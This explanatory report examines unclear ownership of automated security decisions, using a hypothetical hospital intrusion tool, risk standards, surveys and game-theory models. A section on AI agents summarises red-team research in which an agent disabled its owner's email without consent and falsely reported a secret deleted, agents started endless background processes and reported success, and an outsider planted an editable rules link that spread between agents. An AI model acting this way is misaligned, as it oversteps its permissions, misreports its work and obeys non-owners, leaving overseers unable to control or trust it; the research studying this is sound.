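# Accountability gaps in security-critical automated decisions, and how unclear ownership weakens risk assessment

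## What does it mean to own an automated decision?

An automated decision is a choice with practical effect that a machine makes, or that a person approves without forming a separate judgement. Banks grant loans this way, and a mistake usually costs somebody money. Other automated decisions are security-critical, meaning an error can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or the compromise of an important system. Armed forces use software to pick out targets, border agencies match travellers against watchlists, carmakers sell vehicles that steer themselves, and companies let security software block network traffic without human approval.

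Organisations have long-standing ways of dealing with bad security-critical decisions made by people. A supervisor can ask a border guard why he stopped a particular traveller, and can overrule or retrain him. When software stops the traveller, several groups of people have usually contributed to the decision, and there may be no group that both could have changed it and has to answer for it. In the worst case, called an accountability gap, a decision has effects and no one can compel anybody to explain, justify or correct it.

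### A hospital disconnects its own server

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a security tool that watches the traffic from every machine on its network. The tool scores each machine on how likely it is that an intruder controls it, and automatically disconnects any machine whose score passes a threshold. An outside vendor trained the model that produces the scores. The hospital's security team set the threshold. The network team runs the tool from day to day and keeps a short list of machines that it must not disconnect. The clinical engineers, who look after the medical equipment, had no part in any of this, but they depend on machines that the tool can disconnect.

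One night the tool disconnects a server that controls infusion pumps, which feed measured doses of a drug into a patient's vein. A routine software update has produced unusual traffic, and there is no intruder. Nurses work the pumps by hand until the network team reconnects the server.

### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Asking who was responsible for that night can be confusing because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship, quoted in Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role responsibility). He maintained that winter storms were responsible for the wreck (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane (capacity responsibility),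 and the courts held him responsible for the loss of life (liability responsibility). A slightly different division works better for automated decisions: causing an outcome, having authority over it, having to answer for it, and being legally liable for it.

Causing is the broadest of these. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts Hart's scheme, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By that test, the vendor, the security team, the network team, the software update and the tool itself all helped to cause the disconnection. A long list of causes can help an engineer prevent a repeat, but it does not settle whom to blame. Porter and colleagues stress that causation is only one of several conditions that blame and liability require.

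Authority is the power to change or stop the decision. Hart's scheme doesn't list it separately, since it usually comes with a role, but Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) treat "responsibility-as-authority" as a distinct sense of responsibility. A decision right is the recognised authority to take one particular decision, such as switching a system off. Because the authority must be recognised, a network technician on the night shift may be able to disable the tool but have no permission to do so. The tool itself has no legal authority. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that organisations "delegate" to algorithms only in a loose sense, because an algorithm is not a legal subject and cannot receive anyone's legal powers.

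Douglas and colleagues define accountability as answering for something by explaining to others why it happened or failed to happen. They distinguish it from liability, which is the duty to compensate those whom an event has affected.

Legal liability has its own conditions, which vary with the branch of law. In negligence, Porter and colleagues explain, the defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty. Other rules require less. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing, and under strict liability a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Johnson even describes strict liability as liability without any causal connection, but in her own example the company's product did the damage, so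 the company is a cause on the broad test of causation. An injured patient might well win compensation from the hospital while its staff still disagree about whose decision the disconnection was, and the court's ruling can leave the threshold unchanged.

### Ownership, and its two halves

Owning an automated decision means having both the authority to change or stop it and the duty to answer for it. Either can exist without the other, but each is much less useful alone.

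The security team has authority but little answerability. It can move the threshold in a minute. If it answers only for intrusions that get through, and never has to explain itself to the wards, it has good reason to keep the threshold low and disconnect machines on slight suspicion, because other people bear the consequences of a false alarm. Douglas and colleagues distinguish the people who decide about a risk from those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. They argue that people who bear a risk without any say in it are open to domination by those who decide. The patients on the pumps are in that position, and so, to a lesser degree, are the clinical engineers.

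The engineers also show why answerability without authority is a problem. When the pumps stop, the ward rings them, and they have to account for a rule they did not write and cannot change. Porter and colleagues argue that a duty is reasonable to assign if it is clearly stated, suits the context, is practicable with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to answer for a tool without any power over it is not practicable. The same paper describes how doctors who act on a faulty AI recommendation may similarly absorb all the liability because they are last in a long chain of designers, managers and users. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

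### Answering to whom?

A duty to explain means little unless someone can demand the explanation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens therefore treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a manager, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

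Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, separates accountability from a voluntary briefing. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can obtain redress without the power to punish, and because forums sometimes reward. The forum need not act alone. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

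This narrow definition excludes some things that often pass for accountability. If the hospital published a log of every disconnection, that would be transparency, and it would help a forum, but it would not oblige anyone to defend an entry. Giving orders and setting budgets are forms of control, which direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain it. Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, but it can still shape what the actor does next because, as Bovens observes, people who expect hard questions adjust their plans beforehand. If unclear ownership does weaken risk assessment, part of the reason may be that a team expecting no questions about false alarms has less cause to estimate them.

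Scholars disagree about how closely accountability depends on authority. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports the political scientist Lindberg's view that accountability follows a transfer of decision-making power. Whoever handed over the power may demand justification and may take the power back. That fits the hospital's board and its security team. Bovens's account is looser, because many forums never gave the actor any power. A court, for example, can question the security team without having appointed it. The people with the most at stake are also not necessarily the ones who do the questioning. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025), patients entrust their health to experts, while separate authorities at several levels call those experts to account.

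Even a determined forum may not know whom to summon. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, meaning that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it. He describes four ways to deal with it. The forum can treat the hospital as a single body. It can hold the chief executive responsible for everyone below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, which is simple but unfair, except in small bodies that act together. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds this last approach the most morally defensible, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

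*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) treats the AI itself as the possible actor and applies much the same conditions to it: a forum must be able to request information from it, discuss that information with it and sanction it. Kun concludes that today's AI too often meets none of these conditions. Porter and colleagues would object, because in their scheme an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, and talk of transferring such duties to a machine gives people a way to avoid their own. On either view, the hospital's board needs a person to question. Philosophers also describe several kinds of responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

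### The steps of a risk assessment

Risk assessment means finding what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it is, and judging whether that is tolerable. ISO 31000, the international guideline on managing risk, places those three steps within a longer process. BSI's *Risk management* (2018) gives the text as a British Standard. An organisation first settles what it is assessing and how much risk it is willing to take. Applied to the hospital, the rest runs as follows:

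1. Identify the risk. Someone has to think of the possibility that the tool will cut off a healthy machine on which treatment depends.
2. Estimate it. Suppose that 40 machines directly support treatment, and that on any given day each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful disconnection. The hospital should then expect 40 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0004 such events a day, or one in a little under seven years. If a lower threshold doubles the false alarms, the interval halves. The estimate also has to cover how much harm each event would do.
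3. Judge whether the risk is tolerable, by comparing the estimate with the limits chosen at the start. One false alarm in seven years may be acceptable for a machine with a manual backup and unacceptable for one without.
4. Treat the risk. The hospital could exempt the pump server, require a person's approval before the tool disconnects medical equipment, insure itself, or decide against using the tool at all.
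5. Decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is whatever remains after treatment.
6. Monitor the result, since machines, software and attackers all change.

The security tool is a risk treatment, which the hospital bought to reduce the risk of intrusion. ISO 31000 warns that treatments can introduce new risks, and this one did. People who understood both pumps and hackers needed to take the new risk through the six steps separately.

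ISO 31000 also advises top management to identify risk owners, individuals who have "the accountability and authority to manage risk". Owning a decision requires the same two things. The companion vocabulary, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which is identical to the international text, allows a "person or entity", so a committee could qualify. The owner of a risk may not own the decision that affects it. The threshold affects at least two risks, a missed intrusion and a wrongful disconnection, and the hospital might assign them to different people, only one of whom controls the threshold.

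All of this is advice, and ISO's *Risk management* (2018) cannot serve as a basis for certification. The draft third edition is still in development. ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO, 2022), on information security, gives more specific guidance for tools like the hospital's. One clause covers risk owners' approval of the treatment plan, and another covers acceptance of the residual risk.

### Three questions about the night in the hospital

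The vendor could have retrained the model, the security team could have raised the threshold, and the network team could have added the server to its list of exempt machines. Any of these changes might have prevented the disconnection. The clinical engineers knew what the server did, but they could not make any of these changes themselves.

The security team can explain why it chose the threshold, but not why the model gave this server so high a score. The network team can produce a log of when the tool acted. The vendor may be able to explain the score, and its contract may require it to tell the hospital. A patient has no such claim, because contractual duties, as Porter and colleagues note, very rarely extend to third parties.

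Suppose the security team approved the tool with office computers in mind and never learned about the pumps. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision", so by that definition nobody accepted this risk, even though the hospital carried it. The same text notes that residual risk can include risk that no one has identified.

Ownership helps with a particular decision only if the owner is close enough to know about it. A hospital's chief executive formally has authority over everything and answers for everything, and ISO 31000 makes top management accountable for managing risk. But a chief executive who has never heard of the threshold cannot use that authority before the harm occurs, and can explain the decision afterwards only by asking the same four groups.

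This report examines the claim that unclear ownership makes risks harder to assess, decisions harder to justify and errors harder to correct. Part of this is true by definition, because if nobody has the authority to change a rule, nobody can properly correct it. When the authority exists but is divided, as in the hospital's case, or when people do not know who holds it, the claim is empirical and could be false. Opaque models, short staffing or complexity might explain the same failures, and might also be why ownership was unclear in the first place.

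## How does an automated decision end up without an owner?

An automated decision usually ends up without an owner unintentionally. When an organisation divides up the work of building and running a system, one person or group can end up with the authority to change it while another, or nobody, has the duty to answer for it. Some of the ways this happens existed before computers.

### Many contributors and nobody over the whole

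The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands among government officials long before Bovens did. He thought that blaming either the person at the top or everyone collectively distorts what responsibility means. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge individuals. He proposed judging them by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, defends that approach but concedes that it has a limit. After an oil spill, investigators may find many people who made mistakes, but each mistake looks small beside the damage, and even all of them together seem to fall short of it. He rejects the popular excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because if one person can use it, so can all the others, and then no one is responsible.

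Thompson looks for the missing responsibility in the organisation's design. The designers can also be hard to identify, because the structure builds up over years of separate decisions. People who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and people with the power may not have known, though he thinks they usually should have. The clinical engineers and the security team in the hospital case were in roughly these positions. Even if every team had done its own job well, the tool would still have disconnected the pump server, because nobody was responsible for checking how the threshold, the list of exempt machines and the pumps interacted. Thompson proposes appointing someone to oversee the organisation's structure.

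Investigators can also leave responsibility unassigned when they could have assigned it. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and wrote 567 pages about failings across the US government, but it declined to judge individuals, saying its aim was to learn lessons. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart".

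A decision can end up without an owner without any automation, but automating it makes the problem worse by removing the person at the end of the chain, whom others could at least question first.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability may disappear when software replaces people, and she described four barriers to restoring it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates those barriers for machine learning.

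The first barrier is Thompson's problem of many hands, which Helen Nissenbaum found at four levels of computing. A software company may have no one responsible for all the decisions in a product. Separate groups of engineers write its parts and borrow others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that can fail in ways that look like software faults. With the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, safety also depended on the clinic, which the software engineers did not run. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a teaching resource, notes that an operator could not see a patient in trouble if the treatment room's camera was unplugged, and that accidents no one reported could not help prevent later ones.

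Machine learning involves more people in the process. One group frames the problem and chooses the data, another trains and compares models, and others deploy and monitor the result. Many teams start from a model that another company has already trained, and that model is also the work of many people.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. If everyone accepts that software has faults, nobody seems to be to blame for a particular one. Cooper and colleagues argue that statistical systems make this excuse more plausible. They imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can say they expected the errors. If it performs much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, although the cause may be negligence or a change in the patients. Either way, nobody has to explain why a particular patient received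 the wrong result. But the range of bugs seen as inevitable can change. Because debugging tools have improved, some bugs that programmers once excused now count as carelessness.

The third barrier is blaming the computer. Software now does jobs that people in responsible positions used to do, so it is tempting to give the software the blame they would have received. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet is a cause but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues complain that the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" also puts the responsibility on the technology instead of the people who build, own or operate it.

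Nissenbaum called the last barrier "ownership without liability", using "ownership" in its ordinary commercial sense. Software companies own their programs but deny responsibility for what the programs do, often through terms that a customer accepts by opening a package or clicking a button. The company therefore has the authority to change a program without the duty to answer for what it does.

The case for these barriers is based on philosophical argument and examples, which show how accountability could erode but do not measure how much it has. Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are permanent. They attribute them to how companies produce and sell software, and they consider tracing a harm through the stages of machine learning a solvable technical problem. The philosopher Andreas Matthias is less hopeful about machines that learn, which he argues create a responsibility gap.

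### Vendors, operators and users

A company that trains a general-purpose model does not know every use its customers will find for it, and the customers may not know the model's limits. If the model fails in a hospital, the developer can say it never intended the model for hospitals, and the hospital can say nobody warned it. Cooper and colleagues think some of the blame could lie with a developer who left the intended use vague. Safety work can be split in a similar way. For example, Britain's Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, the evidence-backed argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly.

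AI agents involve still more parties. They use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, with little human direction between steps. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up several agents with their own email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an "owner", the person who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions.

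In the first of the eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues describe, someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its entire email setup without the owner's knowledge or consent. It then reported that the secret had been deleted, though the data were still recoverable. The researchers list five candidates for blame: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, who allowed it to run any command, and the company that trained the underlying model. Including the agent is odd, since elsewhere they reserve "responsibility" for people and institutions.

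They conclude that responsibility for such agents is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and leave open whether the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation should be held responsible for it. One technical reason they give is that the agents had no reliable way to verify who was giving an instruction or whose interests came first, and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken most recently.

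The experiment shows this can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and had given the agents unusually broad permissions. Still, every agent had a named owner with authority over it, and it remained unclear who should answer for what the agent did. The owner in the email case could have restricted the agent beforehand but did not know about the request in time to refuse it.

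### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the hospital's security tool at first only sends alerts, and an analyst decides whether to disconnect a machine. After some months the analyst agrees with nearly every alert, so a manager turns on automatic disconnection to save time. The hospital originally approved the tool only to give advice, so that approval does not cover a wrongful disconnection by the tool.

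The same change can happen without anyone altering a setting. If the analyst keeps clicking "approve" but stops checking, the tool makes the decision in practice, while the paperwork still names a person. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed research from several fields. They use the term "authority confusion" for unclear boundaries between what people decide and what an AI system decides. They trace it to ambiguous design when an organisation first divides up the work, and warn that reducing people to clicking buttons makes them complacent.

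National cyber agencies have warned about approvals that an organisation gives once and never revisits. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, an imaginary company lets an agent handle purchasing and reviews its permissions only at installation. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust whatever it does, but the company never reviews that trust. When an attacker gains control of a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and these actions look like the agent's normal work in the logs.

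Shapira and colleagues observed a smaller version of this problem. Some of their agents turned short conversational requests into background processes with no stopping condition, then reported success. A person had asked for something brief, and nobody had approved a process that would run indefinitely.

Staff turnover has a similar effect even when the system stays the same. The engineer who chose the hospital's threshold might leave. Her successor inherits the number without the reasons for it and may hesitate to change it, while the tool keeps applying it every night. Thompson notes in passing that some of an organisation's designers "are no longer around". An organisation that uses AI agents may also lose track of which ones it is running. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who work on AI governance in large companies. Nearly all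 of them wanted to begin with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are still active, so their companies presumably do not have this information yet.

### Systems that set off other systems

Sometimes each system has an owner, but nobody owns their combined effect. The hospital's security tool might disconnect a server because of unusual network traffic, and a separate scheduling system might treat the lost connection as a sign of a broken pump and cancel the next day's treatments. The security team owns the disconnection and the scheduling team owns the cancellations, but neither team decided that unusual traffic should lead to cancelled treatments.

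The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a failure in which a small flaw in how several agents coordinate leads them to keep replanning and passing vague tasks to one another until the computers are overloaded. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. The agencies stress that no single bug causes the failure, so an investigator who searches for the faulty component may not find one. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, listed "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced the document.

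Agents can also pass on instructions that their owners never saw. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to a rules document that the outsider could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. In another case, two agents correctly rejected a fraudulent email and took each other's agreement as confirmation. But both had checked the sender's story through the same chat account, the one the email said an impostor had taken over. Two checks that rely on the same source give little more protection than one, so an organisation that counts them separately will overestimate its protection.

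Elsayed and Jones heard similar worries. One healthcare practitioner explained that an agent often runs with the permissions of the employee who created it. If that employee can read patient records and lets a colleague use the agent, the colleague can read them too, although no one authorised it. Others feared that a company's agent would deal with a supplier's agent, which would then connect to the systems of companies that the first company had never heard of. The practitioners were also "terrified", in Elsayed and Jones's word, of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off. They were more afraid when an agent could alter data, because some of that damage is irreversible. Regulators hold that the organisation deploying an agent should answer for it, but practitioners said that deployers struggle to keep human oversight of every agent and its decisions.

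These interviews show what worries a small group of specialists, but not how many agents lack an owner. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They also surveyed 370 executives, and 76% rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. That figure measures demand for a remedy rather than how common the problem is.

### How common is unclear ownership?

The most quoted figures for 2026 come from a survey commissioned by Fastly, a vendor of web security products. A research firm surveyed 2,000 IT decision-makers at large organisations in the last quarter of 2025. Lehtinen-Vela reports in *The AI Speed Tax*, on Fastly's blog, that 73% said the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of protecting an organisation's systems and data, is ultimately responsible when a breach occurs. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine adds that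 43% said ownership was clear and 43% said it was not.

The two results are compatible, because an organisation can know whom it will blame without knowing who is meant to act. Fastly's CISO, Marshall Erwin, told Fortune (2025) that the company's head of product or engineering decides whether to spend money on fixing a security risk, while he only advises. He argued that accountability should not fall on one person who does not fully own the decision. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the arrangement he describes is a clear example of someone being answerable for a decision he has no authority to make.

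Confusion over who owns the response to an incident affected 51% of "AI-first" businesses, which build AI into their main processes from the start, and 23% of other businesses, according to Lehtinen-Vela. AI may have caused some of the difference, but so may fast growth or frequent reorganisation, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate their effects. Shared responsibility also differs from unclear ownership. In the same survey, 62% said that sharing responsibility improved response times, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

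ISACA, a professional association, has asked more directly about AI. Its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports answers from more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit, cybersecurity and privacy. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI risk, but not security software.

| If an AI system caused harm, who would ultimately be responsible? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Board or executives | 28% |
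| Chief information or technology officer | 18% |
| CISO | 13% |
| Do not know | 20% |

Different organisations may sensibly choose different people, so the spread of answers does not in itself show confusion. The 20% who did not know are better evidence of it, especially as many of them do this kind of work for a living. But some of their employers may have named an owner without telling them. ISACA found the same percentage among its European respondents.

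It seems less clear who has authority over an AI system than who must answer for it. In the global poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA later reported that only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. Just 36% said people approve most AI actions in advance.

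Between a fifth and two-fifths of respondents report unclear ownership, depending on the question. But the questions in both surveys were about breaches or harm in general, and an organisation that can name someone responsible for "AI" as a whole may still have no one who owns a particular threshold.

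## Why does a risk assessment need an owner?

A risk assessment requires someone to make several choices that bind other people. If each group in the hospital case assesses only its own part of the disconnection tool, no one is responsible for some of those choices.

### What goes wrong at each step

The first problem is scope. The security team would assess how well the tool stops intruders, and the clinical engineers would assess how pumps fail. A disconnection that stops the pumps could belong in either assessment, so each team could reasonably assume the other has covered it. Only someone with authority over both teams can decide which assessment should include it.

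If each team assesses only its own equipment, nobody lists the hazards that arise between teams. US aviation rules, as quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, require designers to consider an aircraft's systems "separately and in relation to other systems". The hospital has no such rule. Its list of exempt machines stays accurate only if someone tells the network team whenever a machine starts to support treatment, and neither team would think to list a failure to do so as a hazard.

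Different groups hold the figures needed to estimate the risk. The vendor knows how often the model raises false alarms, the network team knows which machines are exempt, and the clinical engineers know how long a ward can manage its pumps by hand. A security team working alone might assume that every false alarm is about as disruptive as a typical one, which takes up perhaps half an hour of a clerk's time.

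Even a perfect estimate does not settle whether a risk is tolerable. Suppose everyone agrees that the tool will wrongly cut off a treatment machine once in seven years and prevent one serious intrusion in the same period. Weighing interrupted treatment against stolen records is a value judgement, and technical skill does not entitle a team to make it for the patients. Nuclear regulators face the same kind of choice when they specify the attacking force a plant must be able to defeat. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, calls this an inevitably political process, because it balances what operators must spend against the residual risk society must bear. If nobody in a hospital is responsible for making that judgement, the security team makes it by default when it chooses a threshold.

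The hospital then accepts the residual risk by default, because a tool that is already running keeps running while people disagree about it. A new drug, by contrast, normally stays off the ward until someone approves it.

New evidence can also fail to reach anyone who would reopen the assessment. A nurse may report that a pump briefly lost its connection, the network team may see a short disconnection in its log, and the vendor may hear from another hospital that updates cause false alarms. Each report looks minor on its own, and nobody receives all three.

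Warnings were lost in a similar way before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Amy Zegart, who studies American security agencies, described the case in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford. Army commanders kept local files on worrying behaviour but threw them away when a soldier moved to another command. The official evaluation forms that followed him had no room for such warnings unless the writer wanted to block a promotion. The army was also short of psychiatrists, and even superiors who knew about Hasan had reasons to transfer him rather than dismiss him. An owner who receives all the evidence may therefore still prefer not to act on it.

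The owner could be a committee instead of one person, provided its authority covered all the teams.

### Five acceptable risks, one total that nobody accepted

Suppose that five hospital teams each run an automated system that could take a serious wrong action, and that the hospital's limit is a 1% chance of such an action per year. Each team estimates the chance for its own system at 0.8%, sees that this is under the limit, and accepts it. If the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one of them takes a serious wrong action in a given year is

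1 − 0.992^5 ≈ 3.9%.

The combined chance is nearly four times the 1% limit, and nobody accepted that risk. To stay under the limit, each team would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.2%.

The result does not depend much on whether the systems fail independently. As long as each team's 0.8% is right, the combined chance cannot exceed the sum of the five, which is 4%. If the systems tend to fail together, the combined chance is lower, but a day with failures is worse because several systems fail at once. The larger danger is that the 0.8% is too low. A team that tests its system in isolation will miss errors that another system triggers, as with the treatments cancelled after a disconnection, so the true total could be well above 4%.

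An analyst with no authority could do this addition. It is harder to decide whether 3.9% is tolerable and, if not, which team must spend money to reduce its share. Every team can truthfully say that it has met the limit. It may also be unclear whether the limit applied to each system or to the whole hospital, and only someone with authority over the limit can settle that.

### A hazard that everyone sees and nobody reports

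A hazard can persist even when everyone sees it. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of debris on a busy road. Each driver considers phoning the authorities but may leave it to someone else, knowing that many other drivers face the same choice.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and connected it to the diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less when others share the duty to act. In a hospital version, *n* staff members notice the same hazard, and each decides whether to report it without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who reports loses *c*, in time or in friction with colleagues. If at least one person reports, everyone gains *b*, including those who kept quiet. Since *b* is larger than *c*, anyone who expected the others to stay silent would report.

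The staff could settle into having one person always report while the rest rely on them. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, points out that there are *n* such equilibria, one for each person, and that somebody is certain to volunteer in all of them. Naming an owner amounts to choosing one of these equilibria. People who cannot coordinate have no way to choose, so theorists usually study the equilibrium in which everyone reports with the same probability, *p*.

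In that equilibrium, reporting and staying silent must be equally attractive, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. Reporting brings *b* − *c* for certain. Silence brings *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Setting the two equal gives

*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)], and therefore (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*.

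Each person thus stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that all *n* stay silent is that figure raised to the power *n*:

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If reporting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People who see the hazard | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
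| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports rises toward 20%. Each new witness might speak up but also gives the others more reason to keep quiet, and in this model the second effect is slightly stronger.

### How good must a sole owner be?

The zero in the first row holds only if the sole owner notices every hazard. An owner who overlooks 15% of hazards leaves 15% unreported, more than the 13% left by five people who notice every hazard.

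The comparison doesn't change if the five people can overlook hazards too. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) extends the game to groups in which some members cannot or will not act. Suppose each of the five independently overlooks 15% of hazards. Anyone who notices a hazard knows that colleagues may have missed it, and so has more reason to report it. In equilibrium, this exactly offsets the oversights, and the group still leaves 13% of hazards unreported. At this cost, an owner does better than a group of five only by noticing and reporting more than about 87% of hazards.

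The comparison changes if the five people share blind spots. If they all overlook the same 15% of hazards, perhaps because they had the same training, the group leaves about 26% unreported, and an owner with that blind spot does better. The group has a large advantage with obscure hazards. If each person has only a one in five chance of noticing, those who notice can't count on anyone else and always report. Five people then miss 0.8^5, or about 33%, while an owner misses 80%. The danger to the pumps was obscure to the security team but fairly obvious to the clinical engineers, so naming the head of security as owner might have achieved little unless the engineers had a way to inform that person.

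### What the model leaves out

Real colleagues can talk to one another, see whether somebody has already reported a hazard, and face the same choice many times. They also have to put effort into looking for hazards. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) shows that when people must work to find something out, a larger group can raise or lower the chance that anybody succeeds.

The model leaves out anyone who receives the report, which is a more serious omission for the hospital. In the model, one report is enough to secure the benefit for everyone. In the hospital, a report achieves nothing until it reaches someone who can change the threshold or exempt the server, so all five people could report the hazard without any effect. This favours having an owner, whoever does the reporting.

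Experiments support the prediction that individuals do less in larger groups, but mostly contradict the prediction that larger groups fail more often. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less as groups grew, but the proportion of groups without a volunteer fell. Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, for a benefit of €10 each. When volunteering cost €5, 67% of groups of three had a volunteer, close to the model's prediction of 65%, but when it cost €8, only 41% did. All 16 groups of 15 or more people had at least one volunteer, and between 11% and 23% of people in those groups volunteered, compared with the model's prediction of less than 5%.

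Part of the explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues let subjects give up $1 or $4 to help an unlucky member of their group, and estimated that 15% to 36% wanted to be the one who helped, depending on the cost and on whether others would learn of it. In the same experiment, 17% to 42% of subjects did not help even when nobody else could, although the model predicts that a person acting alone will always help.

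How far people rely on others to do a task also depends on whether they see a purpose in it. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to classify hate speech and offered each team a bonus if at least one member did an extra round. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size mattered only in a further experiment, in which the researchers told workers that the extra round served no purpose beyond the money. Hospital staff presumably see a purpose in preventing harm to patients, so the model may exaggerate how far they would rely on each other.

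Campos-Mercade tried to explain when one person alone is more likely to help than a group. Across 80 earlier studies of people in need of help, the lone person was more likely to help in 40% and the group in the other 60%. The lone person was generally more likely to help in situations where more than about 80% of people helped when alone. A laboratory experiment by Campos-Mercade suggests why. People who had paid to help when alone joined new groups of three. If they learned that most potential partners had also paid, 40% of them paid again, compared with about 60% if most had not. A group of conscientious colleagues may therefore need a named owner more than a group of careless ones.

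None of these experiments gave one person formal authority over the others. The closest parallel is *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), which examines groups where one member had different costs or benefits from acting. These groups overcame the diffusion of responsibility, presumably because everyone could guess who would act. Appointing an owner might have the same effect, but it does not make reporting any easier for the person appointed.

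### Can extra checks make a system less safe?

Adding more checkers may not make up for the lack of an owner, even if larger groups usually do produce a volunteer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities, but Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that extra guards could make those facilities less secure.

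One reason is that a backup can introduce a fault that disables everything else. Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight. With one engine, the chance of losing all power is 1%. With two, it drops to about 0.8%, almost all from failures that destroy both engines. With three, it rises to about 1.2%, which is worse than with one. At a nuclear plant, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and each extra guard raises the chance of hiring one.

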